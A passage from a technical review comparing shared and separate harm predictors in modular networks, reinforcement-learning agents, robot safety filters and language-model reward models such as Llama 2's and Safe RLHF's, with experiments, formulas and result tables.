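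Newer work supports the main finding and adds possible remedies. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also holds that architectural separation does not guarantee meaningful roles, and makes modules compete for inputs during training. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) measures the effects of the training loss and the architecture separately. A loss designed to encourage specialisation produced functional modules even in a fully connected network, but physically separate experts did better still. The connected network had to use parameters to cancel interference that never arose between separate experts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modular organisation in models without built-in module boundaries, which suggests that specialisation does not strictly require them.

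Harm modules mostly avoid collapse because engineers give them their own labels and always use their output. This resembles the ground-truth model, in which people assign each module its job. Collapse becomes a risk again if engineers train many interchangeable modules on one overall score and expect one of them to specialise in harm.

### Keeping other jobs out

A module that performs its assigned function may also perform another module's. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* with two modules, each a small recurrent network that received a different handwritten digit. The task was to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needed to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its own digit was odd.

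They varied p, the fraction of possible links between the modules that the network could use. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 with every link present to 0.5 with none. Two of their three specialisation measures began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, or Q above 0.49. With 100 neurons in each module, that still allows 100 links in each direction to carry a single bit. The third measure rose earlier, but not by much until p was about 0.11.

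In the journal version, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4. They then varied the conditions:

- Modules specialised less when the two digits were often equal, because knowing one digit then gave away much about the other.
- Separate inputs increased specialisation strongly. The number of links between the modules then mattered most.
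- When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most. They specialised when each was too small to recognise both digits.
- A narrow bottleneck before the output increased specialisation. Separate outputs reduced it, because one module often took all the decisions and so had to know both digits.

A harm predictor with a separate encoder but a shared camera corresponds to the shared-input case. If it has spare capacity, nothing in the architecture stops it from representing much more than harm. Shrinking the encoder might prevent this, but a small encoder may also fail to represent rare hazards. The correlation result is also discouraging, because harm depends on the same doors and people that the world model represents.

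Béna and Goodman trained both modules together on one task, so training could encourage each module to do the other's work. Training a harm module only on harm labels, by contrast, does not encourage it to represent the delivery schedule unless the schedule helps to predict harm.

Engineers can also penalise shared information directly. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks without the penalty developed units that responded to a mixture of tasks, even though the task had two independent memory channels. With the penalty, two groups of units took on different functions. But the same penalty between a harm module and a world model would remove information that one of them needs.

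### Shortcuts through the inputs

Modules also fail to specialise when their inputs offer a shortcut. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied linear networks, whose learning they could calculate exactly. Each object in their data has inputs for general features, such as size, shape and colour, and an identity input unique to that object. Some outputs depend on the features, and others are unique to the object.

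Three yes-or-no features give eight objects. A network that relies on identities has to be trained on all eight, whereas one that relies on features needs only three linearly independent examples. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57 percent of the time, and four are enough 91 percent of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary dense network never learns to derive the feature outputs from the features alone. Giving those outputs their own hidden layers doesn't solve the problem if the layers still receive the identity inputs. Feature and identity information have to be separate at both the input and the output.

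"Never" covers both harmless and serious cases. It follows from their equations that, after training on every object, the share of a feature output that comes from identity inputs is

k r² / (2ⁿ + k r²),

where n is the number of features, k the number of copies of the identity input and r its strength. For three features and one identity input of strength 1, the share is one ninth, which would rarely change a yes-or-no decision. At strength 3 it is 53 percent.

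The delivery robot's camera can see door numbers, which are identity inputs of this kind. If most recorded collisions happened at door 14, a harm module could learn to associate harm with door 14 instead of with fast-moving doors. It would then reject safe actions there and miss harm at other doors. Giving the module its own weights and labels would not prevent this, but masking the door numbers might.

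Separate encoders did better in a test with images. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to output both the individual digits and the number they formed, from 0 to 999. With shared layers, training on the full number made the digit outputs generalise worse. Using two parallel sets of layers, each with half the filters, removed this interference, even though both sets read the same image. The images contained no separate identity marker, which may be why the inputs did not need to be separated.

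### How much data a module needs

Accidents are rare, so a harm module that can learn from fewer examples has an advantage. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analyse tasks whose answer is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few combinations of the inputs. In their model, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, but the number needed by a modular network with the same structure as the task doesn't depend on the dimension, provided each module receives only a few inputs.

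In practice, ordinary training did not produce this advantage. On a task built from sums of sine waves, a randomly initialised modular network did worse than a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before normal training to search for the input directions that let the smallest weights fit the data. With this step, the modular network beat both alternatives, although the number of examples it needed still grew with dimension. In a variant where each part depended on the distance from a point, the average test loss was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the modular network with the new step.

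*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports a clearer success on a simpler problem. Networks with built-in modules learned functions of two inputs and generalised outside the range of the training data. Fully connected networks and networks with a bottleneck had sizeable generalisation gaps outside that range.

Suppose the delivery robot's harm is the sum of a collision risk, which depends on the door's speed and distance, and a spill risk, which depends on the load and the slope. A small module for each risk could then learn from far fewer accidents than one network that takes the whole scene as input. The advantage shrinks if the risks interact, as when a spill makes the robot skid into someone. Designers who choose a few inputs by hand may also leave out an important one.

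### Policy and value networks

The best-studied comparison of shared and separate networks comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Many such agents train a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which predicts future reward and helps train the policy. Like a harm estimate, the value function predicts the long-term results of behaviour from the same observations the policy uses.

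Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Their baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm, with one network for both the policy and the value function. Simply splitting this network in two made PPO perform much worse. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so the policy relies on the value function's errors to learn useful features.

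Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) keeps two networks but periodically transfers features between them. After every 32 rounds of policy training, the policy network also learns to predict value from all those rounds' data, while a penalty discourages changes to its choice of actions. PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game, but transferring too often hurt performance.

Cobbe and colleagues got almost the same result from a single network. They blocked value errors from changing the shared layers during policy training, but allowed those changes during the transfer phase. In the terms used for harm estimates, the value predictor alternated between a frozen-latent head and a joint head. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling when one training signal could change the other's features, rather than from having two sets of weights.

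Raileanu and Fergus describe another problem with sharing features between a policy and a value function. Predicting value can require details of a particular level that are useless for choosing actions. In one game, two levels look equivalent at the start and require the same move, but one takes an agent 24 steps and the other 50. A value function can use background colour to distinguish them, and a policy that shares its features may then depend on the background too.

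The DAAC algorithm uses two networks. Instead of using value transfer, it trains the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy's features to reveal less about how far the episode has progressed. The table gives average scores after training on 200 levels per game, with PPO's score set to 100.

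| Algorithm | Arrangement | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | two networks, periodic value transfer | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | two networks, advantage prediction | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | DAAC with hidden episode progress | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference between DAAC and IDAAC is negligible. PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC generalised better. A version that added advantage prediction to a shared network generalised worse than DAAC, which suggests that the value errors themselves were harmful.

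Later algorithms changed how the transfer works. *DNA* (2022) transfers value features using only the current batch of data. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DCPG, a variant of PPG that delays the value targets. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues found that transfer improved performance only with large and varied batches.

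They also found that plain separation improved PPO, contrary to Cobbe and colleagues' result on the same games. Their separated networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. The reason for the conflict is unclear, so it would be unwise to assume that either result holds in general.

### What separated networks keep and lose

Garcin and colleagues also measured what each network represented after separation. The table shows the change in information compared with a shared PPO network.

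| Information in the latent | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action linked two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states were successive | −96% | +324% |

The policy network lost nearly all its information about which state follows which, because it could select good actions without that information. The value network gained that information, because a state's value depends on the states that follow it.

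Something similar could happen to a separate harm module, depending on what it is trained to predict. A module that predicts all future harm resembles the value network, so learning the dynamics would help it, but one that only labels actions as allowed or blocked is closer to the policy network and may discard them. The comparison is imperfect because this value function scores states. A harm estimate also has to distinguish between actions, and the value network lost information about those.

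The training signals also differ in quality. In these games, the value function had a richer signal than the policy. In the delivery robot, the world model learns from every frame while the harm module learns from rare accidents, so the harm module, like the policy, has the poorer signal. It would probably benefit from occasional transfer from the world model, for instance by learning to predict the next latent while a penalty holds its harm scores steady, but none of these studies tested that arrangement.

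### Tests for leakage

Engineers can check whether a boundary holds by looking for leakage, meaning that one module contains or depends on something that belongs to another. Béna and Goodman used three tests on their digit modules:

- For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new one to name each digit from a single module's activity.
- For ablation, they trained a readout on both modules, blanked one module and measured the loss of accuracy on each digit.
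- For correlation, they held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

Each result was rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1. If a probe correctly identifies a module's own digit 91 percent of the time and the other digit 55 percent of the time, with chance at 10 percent, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5. The module's specialisation is the difference, 0.4.

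Probes can be misleading because they can learn the task themselves. In Béna and Goodman's earlier version, retraining a module's whole readout gave excellent accuracy even when the module's recurrent weights were random, because the module's activity still contained most of the original image. They solved this by making the probe read a bottleneck of five neurons. Engineers testing a harm module should at least run the same probe on an untrained copy.

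Experimenters also have to decide what counts as leakage. A harm module should represent the speed of the door, so finding it there isn't leakage. Finding the delivery deadline there is more suspicious, but a probe might recover it from the number of people in the corridor, which is a legitimate cue for harm. Changing the deadline while keeping the scene and the action fixed is a better test, because the harm score should stay the same.

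Ablation shows what a module contributes, not just what it contains. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses it to distinguish functional modules from statistical artefacts. If blanking the harm module makes the world model's predictions worse, the two are not separate. If blanking it changes nothing, the module may be useless, or another part of the agent may duplicate its work. Engineers would have to blank both parts to tell which.

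Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at every time step and found that it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate over many links. With noisy inputs it kept falling, because further communication remained useful. If a planner and a harm module exchange information during a long search, engineers should therefore test for leakage at both the start and the end of the search.

Separate modules can still influence each other through the data they collect. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, the separated policy network held 37 percent more information about future reward than a shared network, although no value errors reached its weights directly. The fraction of the available information that the policy extracted from its observations had not changed significantly, so the value function had mainly steered the agent towards observations that contained more information about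 future reward.

A harm module can do the same by keeping the robot away from certain places. To test for this, engineers could train two agents with different penalties for lateness and compare their harm scores on the same recorded scenes. If the scores differ, they could retrain both harm modules on identical recordings. If the difference then disappears, it came from the data, but if it persists, that suggests a connection inside the agents.

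## Experiments with harm predictors in robots and simulated worlds

Robots and simulated agents allow a more direct test than digits or video games, because researchers can train a harm predictor on labelled collisions, spills or burns and then observe how the agent uses it. Most of these experiments study a single design, but one compares three degrees of separation on the same task. In that experiment, a separate encoder did much better than either form of sharing, although separation may not be the only reason.

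### SafeDreamer's joint head

SafeDreamer is an early example of a joint head that works well. Huang and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, such as reaching a target or pushing a box, in which a robot had to avoid obstacles using only camera images. In one version, the planner samples many action sequences and uses the world model to predict each one's reward and harm. If enough sequences stay within the harm limit, the planner chooses among those by reward. Otherwise it looks for the sequences with the least predicted harm.

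A version of SafeDreamer that uses the world model only to train its policy earned about as much reward as earlier world-model agents such as LAMBDA, while incurring 94.3 percent less safety cost. On two tasks, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, the agent it extends, which ignores safety cost.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the older agents differed in many ways and no version of SafeDreamer had a separate harm encoder. In a more informative test, Huang and colleagues found that the world model's reconstruction loss and the size of its latent strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce safety violations. A joint head therefore depends on what the rest of the training keeps in the latent. Training an encoder to reconstruct images pushes it to keep information about visible obstacles, even without harm labels.

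### What a predictive world model can leave out

JEPA world models lack that pressure because they predict latents instead of images. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) examines the unstable modes that such a model can lose. These are directions in which a small deviation keeps growing unless a controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart.

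Suppose the delivery robot carries a tall stack of parcels. Let u be the tilt of the stack, s the robot's speed and a the acceleration command, with

u′ = 1.2u + a and s′ = 0.5s + a.

An encoder that keeps only s can predict its next latent perfectly, because s′ depends only on s and a. If s is Gaussian, the encoder can also rescale it to satisfy LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint. The training loss is then at its minimum, but a controller that reads this latent has no information about how far the stack was leaning at the start. Without correction, that lean grows 38-fold in 20 steps.

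Toso and colleagues prove that such cases exist among linear systems, and that a controller using only the latent can stabilise a linear system if and only if the encoder keeps every unstable mode. The proof shows that ordinary training permits the loss of an unstable mode, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, a linear feedback controller using a normally trained latent failed in all ten trials. A planner that searched through action sequences succeeded in all ten with the same kind of world model, so the latent must have kept some information about the pole.

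The remedy is to train an extra network to recover the agent's actions over several steps from the first and last latents. If it recovers them exactly, and the actions in the data vary enough, the encoder must have kept every direction that actions can reach in those steps. With this addition, the linear controller succeeded in all ten trials. A simulated two-legged robot moved forward 9.15 metres on average, compared with less than 0.7 metres under the usual training.

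The guarantee covers only what the agent can affect. The delivery robot's own acceleration tilts the parcels, so the remedy preserves information about the tilt. But the robot's actions don't open the door, so an encoder could discard all information about the door and still allow every action to be recovered perfectly.

### Three designs in one maze

Mootz and colleagues used a world model with this remedy in a task where the agent cannot move the hazard. A ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with seven free cells, and in each episode a block occupies one of them. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two successive camera images, which are the only input that shows the block.

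Each action consists of five pushes on the ball. The filter either allows the action or makes the ball brake. An action counts as harmful if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions, of which 16.8 percent were harmful, and built three filters:

- The frozen-latent head reads the 192 numbers of a world model trained without harm labels.
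- The joint head reads a latent of the same size from the same kind of world model, but errors in predicting the harm label also changed the encoder.
- The separate encoder is a small convolutional network that produces 20 numbers. Four are the ball's position and velocity, and the other 16 come from the images. Its training used only harm labels and the time the ball needs to brake.

They then trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to let through about 2 percent of harmful actions. Because each filter misses about the same share of harmful actions, the main difference to look for is how many safe actions each one refuses.

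### Overlap as a minimum refusal rate

They also wanted a measure of the latent that did not depend on how well a classifier had learned to use it. Because recorded transitions almost never have exactly the same latent, they sorted the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one harmful transition.

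Here is an invented example with 100 safe transitions and 20 harmful ones:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Harmful transitions | Decision if no harm may be missed | Safe transitions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | allow | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | refuse | 30 |
| C | 20 | 6 | refuse | 20 |
| D | 0 | 13 | refuse | 0 |

The overlap is 50 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no harm in these data must refuse cells B, C and D, since each contains a harmful transition. It therefore refuses the 50 safe transitions in B and C. It need not refuse any others, so the overlap is the lowest false-refusal rate such a filter can achieve. The same reasoning applies to any data and any division into cells.

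A single harmful transition makes its whole cell count towards the overlap. In the example, allowing cell B would miss one harm in 20 but cut false refusals from 50 to 20 percent. The measure also changes with the number of cells. When Mootz and colleagues used 200 clusters, the overlap fell from about 45 to 37 percent for the separate encoder and from about 97 to 85 percent for the frozen latent. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every setting they tried. However, the overlap doesn't predict how often a trained classifier will refuse safe actions, because a classifier can distinguish transitions within a cell.

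### What the three filters did

The table combines results from recorded actions and from runs in which a planner chose the actions. The planner used the original world model with all three filters.

| Measure | Frozen-latent head | Joint head | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Missed harm, all harmful actions | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Missed harm, collisions due to the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
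| False refusals | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending against a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending against the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Every calibrated filter missed about 2 percent of harmful actions, as intended. But most harmful actions were collisions with walls, which never move, so a filter could meet the overall limit while missing about one in seven of the collisions that the block caused. A delivery robot whose filter was calibrated on all its accidents together could have the same problem with people behind doors, and engineers would notice only if they calibrated for that hazard separately.

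To test whether the latents encoded the block's position, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was harmful in one scene and safe in the other. The frozen-latent head refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The two latents in a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than the latents of harmful scenes from different pairs. The images showed the block's position, but the encoder had discarded it. The joint head made the right decision for both scenes in 10 percent of the pairs, and the separate encoder did so in 86 percent.

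Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of episodes ended in a collision with a wall and 11 percent in a collision with the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that most episodes ended before it reached the goal.

The separate encoder allowed wall contacts in about nine of 150 episodes (6 percent), more than the other filters did. Part of the difference is probably due to exposure, because a stopped ball can't hit anything. An engineer who found that rate too high could lower the threshold. On recorded actions, the separate encoder refused 28.0 percent of safe actions when calibrated to miss only 0.2 percent of harm, which is still fewer than the other filters refused when calibrated to miss 2 percent. Mootz and colleagues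 did not run the planner at the stricter setting, so its effect on goals and wall contacts is unknown.

### How much of the gain comes from separation

The experiment covers one maze and one type of world model, and its three designs differ in more than their degree of separation. The two world-model encoders are transformers with 192 outputs, while the separate encoder is convolutional and has 20. Mootz and colleagues did not train a transformer on harm labels alone or put a convolutional encoder inside the world model, so the type of network may account for some of the gain. They also trained each world model only once but the separate encoder three times.

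The joint head's trial was particularly limited because it used only one weight for the harm loss, a value of one. A higher weight might have forced the encoder to keep information about the block, perhaps making the planner's predictions less accurate. SafeDreamer's results suggest that a joint head can work when the rest of the training also favours keeping information about obstacles. The maze experiment is therefore too limited to show that adding harm labels to a world model achieves little.

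Mootz and colleagues also gave the same small classifier the full state of the simulator, which consists of the exact positions of the ball and the block and the ball's velocity. No latent can contain more information about harm than this state does, if we measure that information as conditional information. Yet this classifier refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, compared with 16.1 percent for the separate encoder. Lost information therefore can't explain the whole difference between the designs.

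The form of the information must matter too. Neither the frozen latent nor the ball's position and velocity included information about the block, but the classifier refused 30.2 percent of safe actions when given the latent and 55.6 percent when given only position and velocity. Training on harm labels presumably arranged the separate encoder's features so that a small network could use them. In Li and Shen's terms, the separate encoder reduced the accessibility or fitting gap as well as the information gap. A larger classifier on the frozen latent might recover some of that advantage, but it could not recover the missing information about the block.

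The task also made separation easy, because each filter had to judge only five pushes and the braking after them. A network can learn from labels which short actions end in a collision without learning much about how the world moves. A filter that had to predict several seconds ahead, in a scene where someone might open a door, would need far more of the dynamics that the world model already has. Nobody has yet run the three-way comparison on such a task.

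### Harm that the camera cannot show

The separate encoder succeeded because the block was visible. Kim and colleagues used a robot arm and two kitchen tasks to study hazards that a camera can't see. They call it an estimation gap when the observations don't show whether harm is happening now, and a prediction gap when harm is visible once it happens but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

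In their wax task, the filter worked much less well when its world model lacked infrared images. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax counted as overheated above 72°C. The ordinary policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. It did so in all 20 trials when the world model received colour and infrared images, but in only three of 20 with colour images alone.

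Ordinary accuracy would have shown little sign of this failure. A linear classifier labelled 87 percent of frames correctly from the colour latent and 97 percent from the infrared latent. Because most frames were safe, a classifier could score well with little information about temperature. The colour latent removed only 22 percent of the uncertainty about the harm label, while the infrared latent removed 80 percent.

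Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though its encoder revealed no more about the current temperature than the colour-only encoder did. Learning to predict infrared images seems to have taught the world model how actions affect heat, so that the filter learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely.

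Without infrared input, the filter still could not identify when to act. It intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than it did with infrared input, when it typically intervened just before the wax overheated. The result is relevant to choosing a degree of separation because the extra labels improved the filter by changing a shared world model. The experiment did not include a separate encoder trained only to label frames as safe or unsafe, but such an encoder would have no obvious way to learn the same thing about lifting.

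### The opaque bottle

In the rice task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full or empty, so the camera could not see whether there was rice inside. Colour images removed 96 percent of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, because spilled rice was visible on the plate, but they were much less useful for predicting a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that led to failure. With a touch sensor added to the arm's finger, the model made that mistake only once.

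Calibration mostly compensated for these low harm estimates by making the filter refuse more movements. Kim and colleagues set each filter's threshold using 50 recorded spills, with a target of 12 percent missed harm. The colour-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted failure probability of 0.02 or more, compared with 0.24 or more for the filter with touch.

| Bottle | Poured with colour only | Poured with colour and touch | What pouring means |
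|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% | missed harm |
| Empty | 18% | 60% | correct permission |

Both filters missed harm at the same rate, but the false refusal rate was 82 percent without touch and 40 percent with it. The colour-only filter allowed pouring about as often from a full bottle as from an empty one, as one would expect if it could barely tell them apart.

A separate encoder would not have helped, because a closed bottle looks the same with or without rice inside. The harm channel needs a new input, such as a touch sensor or a scale, to distinguish the bottles.

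When a filter performs badly, engineers can check whether the encoder or a missing sensor is the cause by training a second harm predictor directly on the raw observations and comparing it with one that uses the world model's latent. If the new predictor does much better, the encoder has probably discarded information relevant to harm, and a separate encoder or a better joint head could restore it. If both do badly despite plenty of data, a missing sensor is the more likely cause.

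### Unfamiliar states and new kinds of harm

A filter that relies on a world model's predictions also inherits the model's mistakes about unfamiliar states. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, it showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction would have let the car enter.

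Checking whether the predicted latents look unusual doesn't solve the problem, because the false predictions look like ordinary training data. Seo and colleagues instead train several small networks to predict the world model's next latent and measure how much they disagree. They treat strong disagreement as a second kind of failure. If ℓ(z) is the ordinary safety margin, u the disagreement, ε its threshold and κ a positive scale, the new margin is

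min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

It becomes negative when the state looks harmful or when the networks disagree too much, so the filter can learn to avoid both. The filter avoided failures that the training data barely covered, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, including in a game where a person used the arm to remove blocks from a tower.

This design separates part of the harm judgement from the world model's own prediction but still uses the world model's encoder. If the encoder gives the same latent to an open and a closed door, all the small networks can make the same wrong prediction. Calibration controls only how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, so it does not limit missed harm. The extra caution also produces a false refusal when a state is new but not dangerous.

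Sharing a world model helps when the definition of harm changes. *AnySafe* lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. Its filter treats states similar to that image as failures and uses the existing world model to predict whether an action leads to one. Any image in the world model's data can be used as the forbidden situation during training, so the user can later switch to a new one without retraining the filter.

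For a given constraint, this adjustable filter performed about as well as a filter trained for that constraint alone. Similarity in the world model's raw latent space often matched users' meaning poorly, so the design needs an extra trained layer. A separate encoder trained on one set of harm labels could not adapt this way, because its training might have removed the features that a new definition of harm needs.

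### A project that removed hazards from the world model

The Recursive Ethical Engine (REE) took separation further than any of these robots. Daniel Golden, a psychiatrist, develops it alone under the name Latent Fields. *What if harm avoidance were structural rather than learned?* explains that the aim is to keep harm evaluation in a separate representation from both the agent's goals and its world model, so that goal pressure can't distort it. The agent moves around a simulated grid with hazards and resources.

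Earlier versions of REE estimated harm from the world latent, which REE corrects for changes caused by the agent's own movement. Getting closer to a hazard is one of those changes, so the correction lowered the harm estimate as the agent approached, according to Latent Fields' *SD-010* (2026). In March 2026 Golden took hazard information out of the world observations and gave it its own input and encoder. In one test after the change, contact with hazards fell roughly tenfold.

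The split caused trouble when REE needed world and harm information together. To judge whether the agent had caused some harm, the system was meant to compare the harm expected from the chosen action with the harm expected from another. Golden originally planned to predict the next world latent for each action and use a small network, called a bridge, to convert it into a harm latent. The bridge had an R² of 0, so it predicted no better than always giving the average. Latent Fields' *SD-011* (2026) attributes this to the architecture and rules out fixing it by tuning, because the world latent no longer contained any information about hazards.

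Golden responded by building a second forward model inside the harm channel. It predicts the next harm latent from the current one and the action, and Latent Fields' *ARC-033* (2026) reports an R² of 0.914 for it. Successive harm latents have a correlation of about 0.9, so a model that always predicted no change would already score about 0.8. In an earlier experiment, the R² for predicting the change itself was 0.641.

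In the test that produced the 0.914, the system still failed to attribute harm to the agent's actions. Golden blamed unfinished connections between components rather than the forward model. Latent Fields' *Self-Attribution Per Reafferent Stream* (2026) records that on 18 April 2026, after 28 failed experiments, Golden abandoned the method of comparing actions. The method had passed once while it still used the world latent, but never after it moved to the harm channel.

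That history fits the idea that separation made attribution harder, but doesn't establish it. Golden changed many other parts of the system over the same period, and some runs contained hardly any harm that the agent caused. In one late experiment, the three runs had one, 156 and two such events. The replacement method predicts only the result of the action taken, and treats a large error as a sign that something else caused the harm. Latent Fields' *SD-031* (2026) describes a matching forward model that Golden added for the world latent in June, before running its main validation. REE thus ended up with two models of the effects of actions, one for each channel.

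REE provides little evidence about designs other than its own. Latent Fields' *Roadmap* (2026) reports about 198 experiments by early April 2026, of which 51 passed, 123 failed and 22 ended in errors. One person chose the pass criteria, the environment was a simple grid, and no experiment varied only the degree of separation.

The bridge's failure is the most credible result because it follows from what Golden removed from the world observations. Adding a separate harm sensor would not have caused it. Engineers who want a separate harm sensor and also want to use the world model to predict how an action would affect people can leave the hazards visible to both the sensor and the model.

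## Harm scores built from language models

A robot's separate harm encoder often starts from random weights and has to learn from a small number of labelled accidents. Developers of language models can avoid much of this difficulty. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text, and in the process it learns a great deal about the world, including how people get hurt. Developers can then copy the network and train the copy on harm labels. The copy has its own labels and weights, like a separate encoder, but it starts with the main model's knowledge.

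### Llama 2's two reward models

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model using human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its responses score higher. A single reward model combines harm and helpfulness in one score.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early system with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Both started as copies of the chat model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. Meta did this so that the reward models would have the same knowledge as the chat model. A reward model with less knowledge might give a high score to a confident, made-up claim because it couldn't detect that the claim was false.

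The table shows how often each model picked the response that people preferred. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one response significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model did better on its own subject, but the safety model's advantage on safety was small. The comparison understates the benefit of specialised labels, because the helpfulness model had also trained on some safety comparisons. Meta trained the safety model on 10 percent helpfulness data, which helped it most when comparing two safe responses.

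During reinforcement learning, Meta switched between the safety and helpfulness scores instead of adding them. It used the safety score if the prompt might draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. A response that scored 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness therefore earned 0.10 on any prompt. If its safety score had been 0.16, it would have earned 0.90 on an ordinary prompt. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55 percent of unsafe responses, and 89 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe. Meta therefore had to rely on the rule for risky prompts to deal with many of the unsafe responses that the threshold missed.

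### Safe RLHF and its adjustable penalty

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the labels more thoroughly. Annotators marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this way of labelling, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label, so a helpfulness score can't replace a harm score.

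A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C from the harm labels. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the cost model's loss is

−ln σ(C_w − C_l) − ln σ(s_w C_w) − ln σ(s_l C_l),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model to rank the pair, and the other two put harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without those two terms, the scores would have no fixed zero, and a limit on cost would mean nothing.

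The goal is to maximise the average reward R while keeping the average cost plus a constant d at or below zero. Like two variants of SafeDreamer, Safe RLHF enforces the limit with an adjustable multiplier λ on the cost. Training repeats these steps:

1. The chat model answers a batch of prompts.
2. The reward and cost models score every answer.
3. The algorithm averages the costs and adds d, which gives J.
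4. It updates λ, in the simplest version to max(0, λ + ηJ), where η is a small step size.
5. It adjusts the chat model to increase R − λC.

Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, the detailed answer scores 3.5 and the cautious one 1.5, so training favours the detailed one. If harmful answers remain common, λ rises, and once it passes 1 the cautious answer scores higher.

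The limit applies to the average cost rather than to each response. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 would satisfy it when d = 0. Dai and colleagues first used the stricter requirement that every response be harmless, but replaced it because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce such a rule.

### What separate scores achieved

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and collected new labels each time. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

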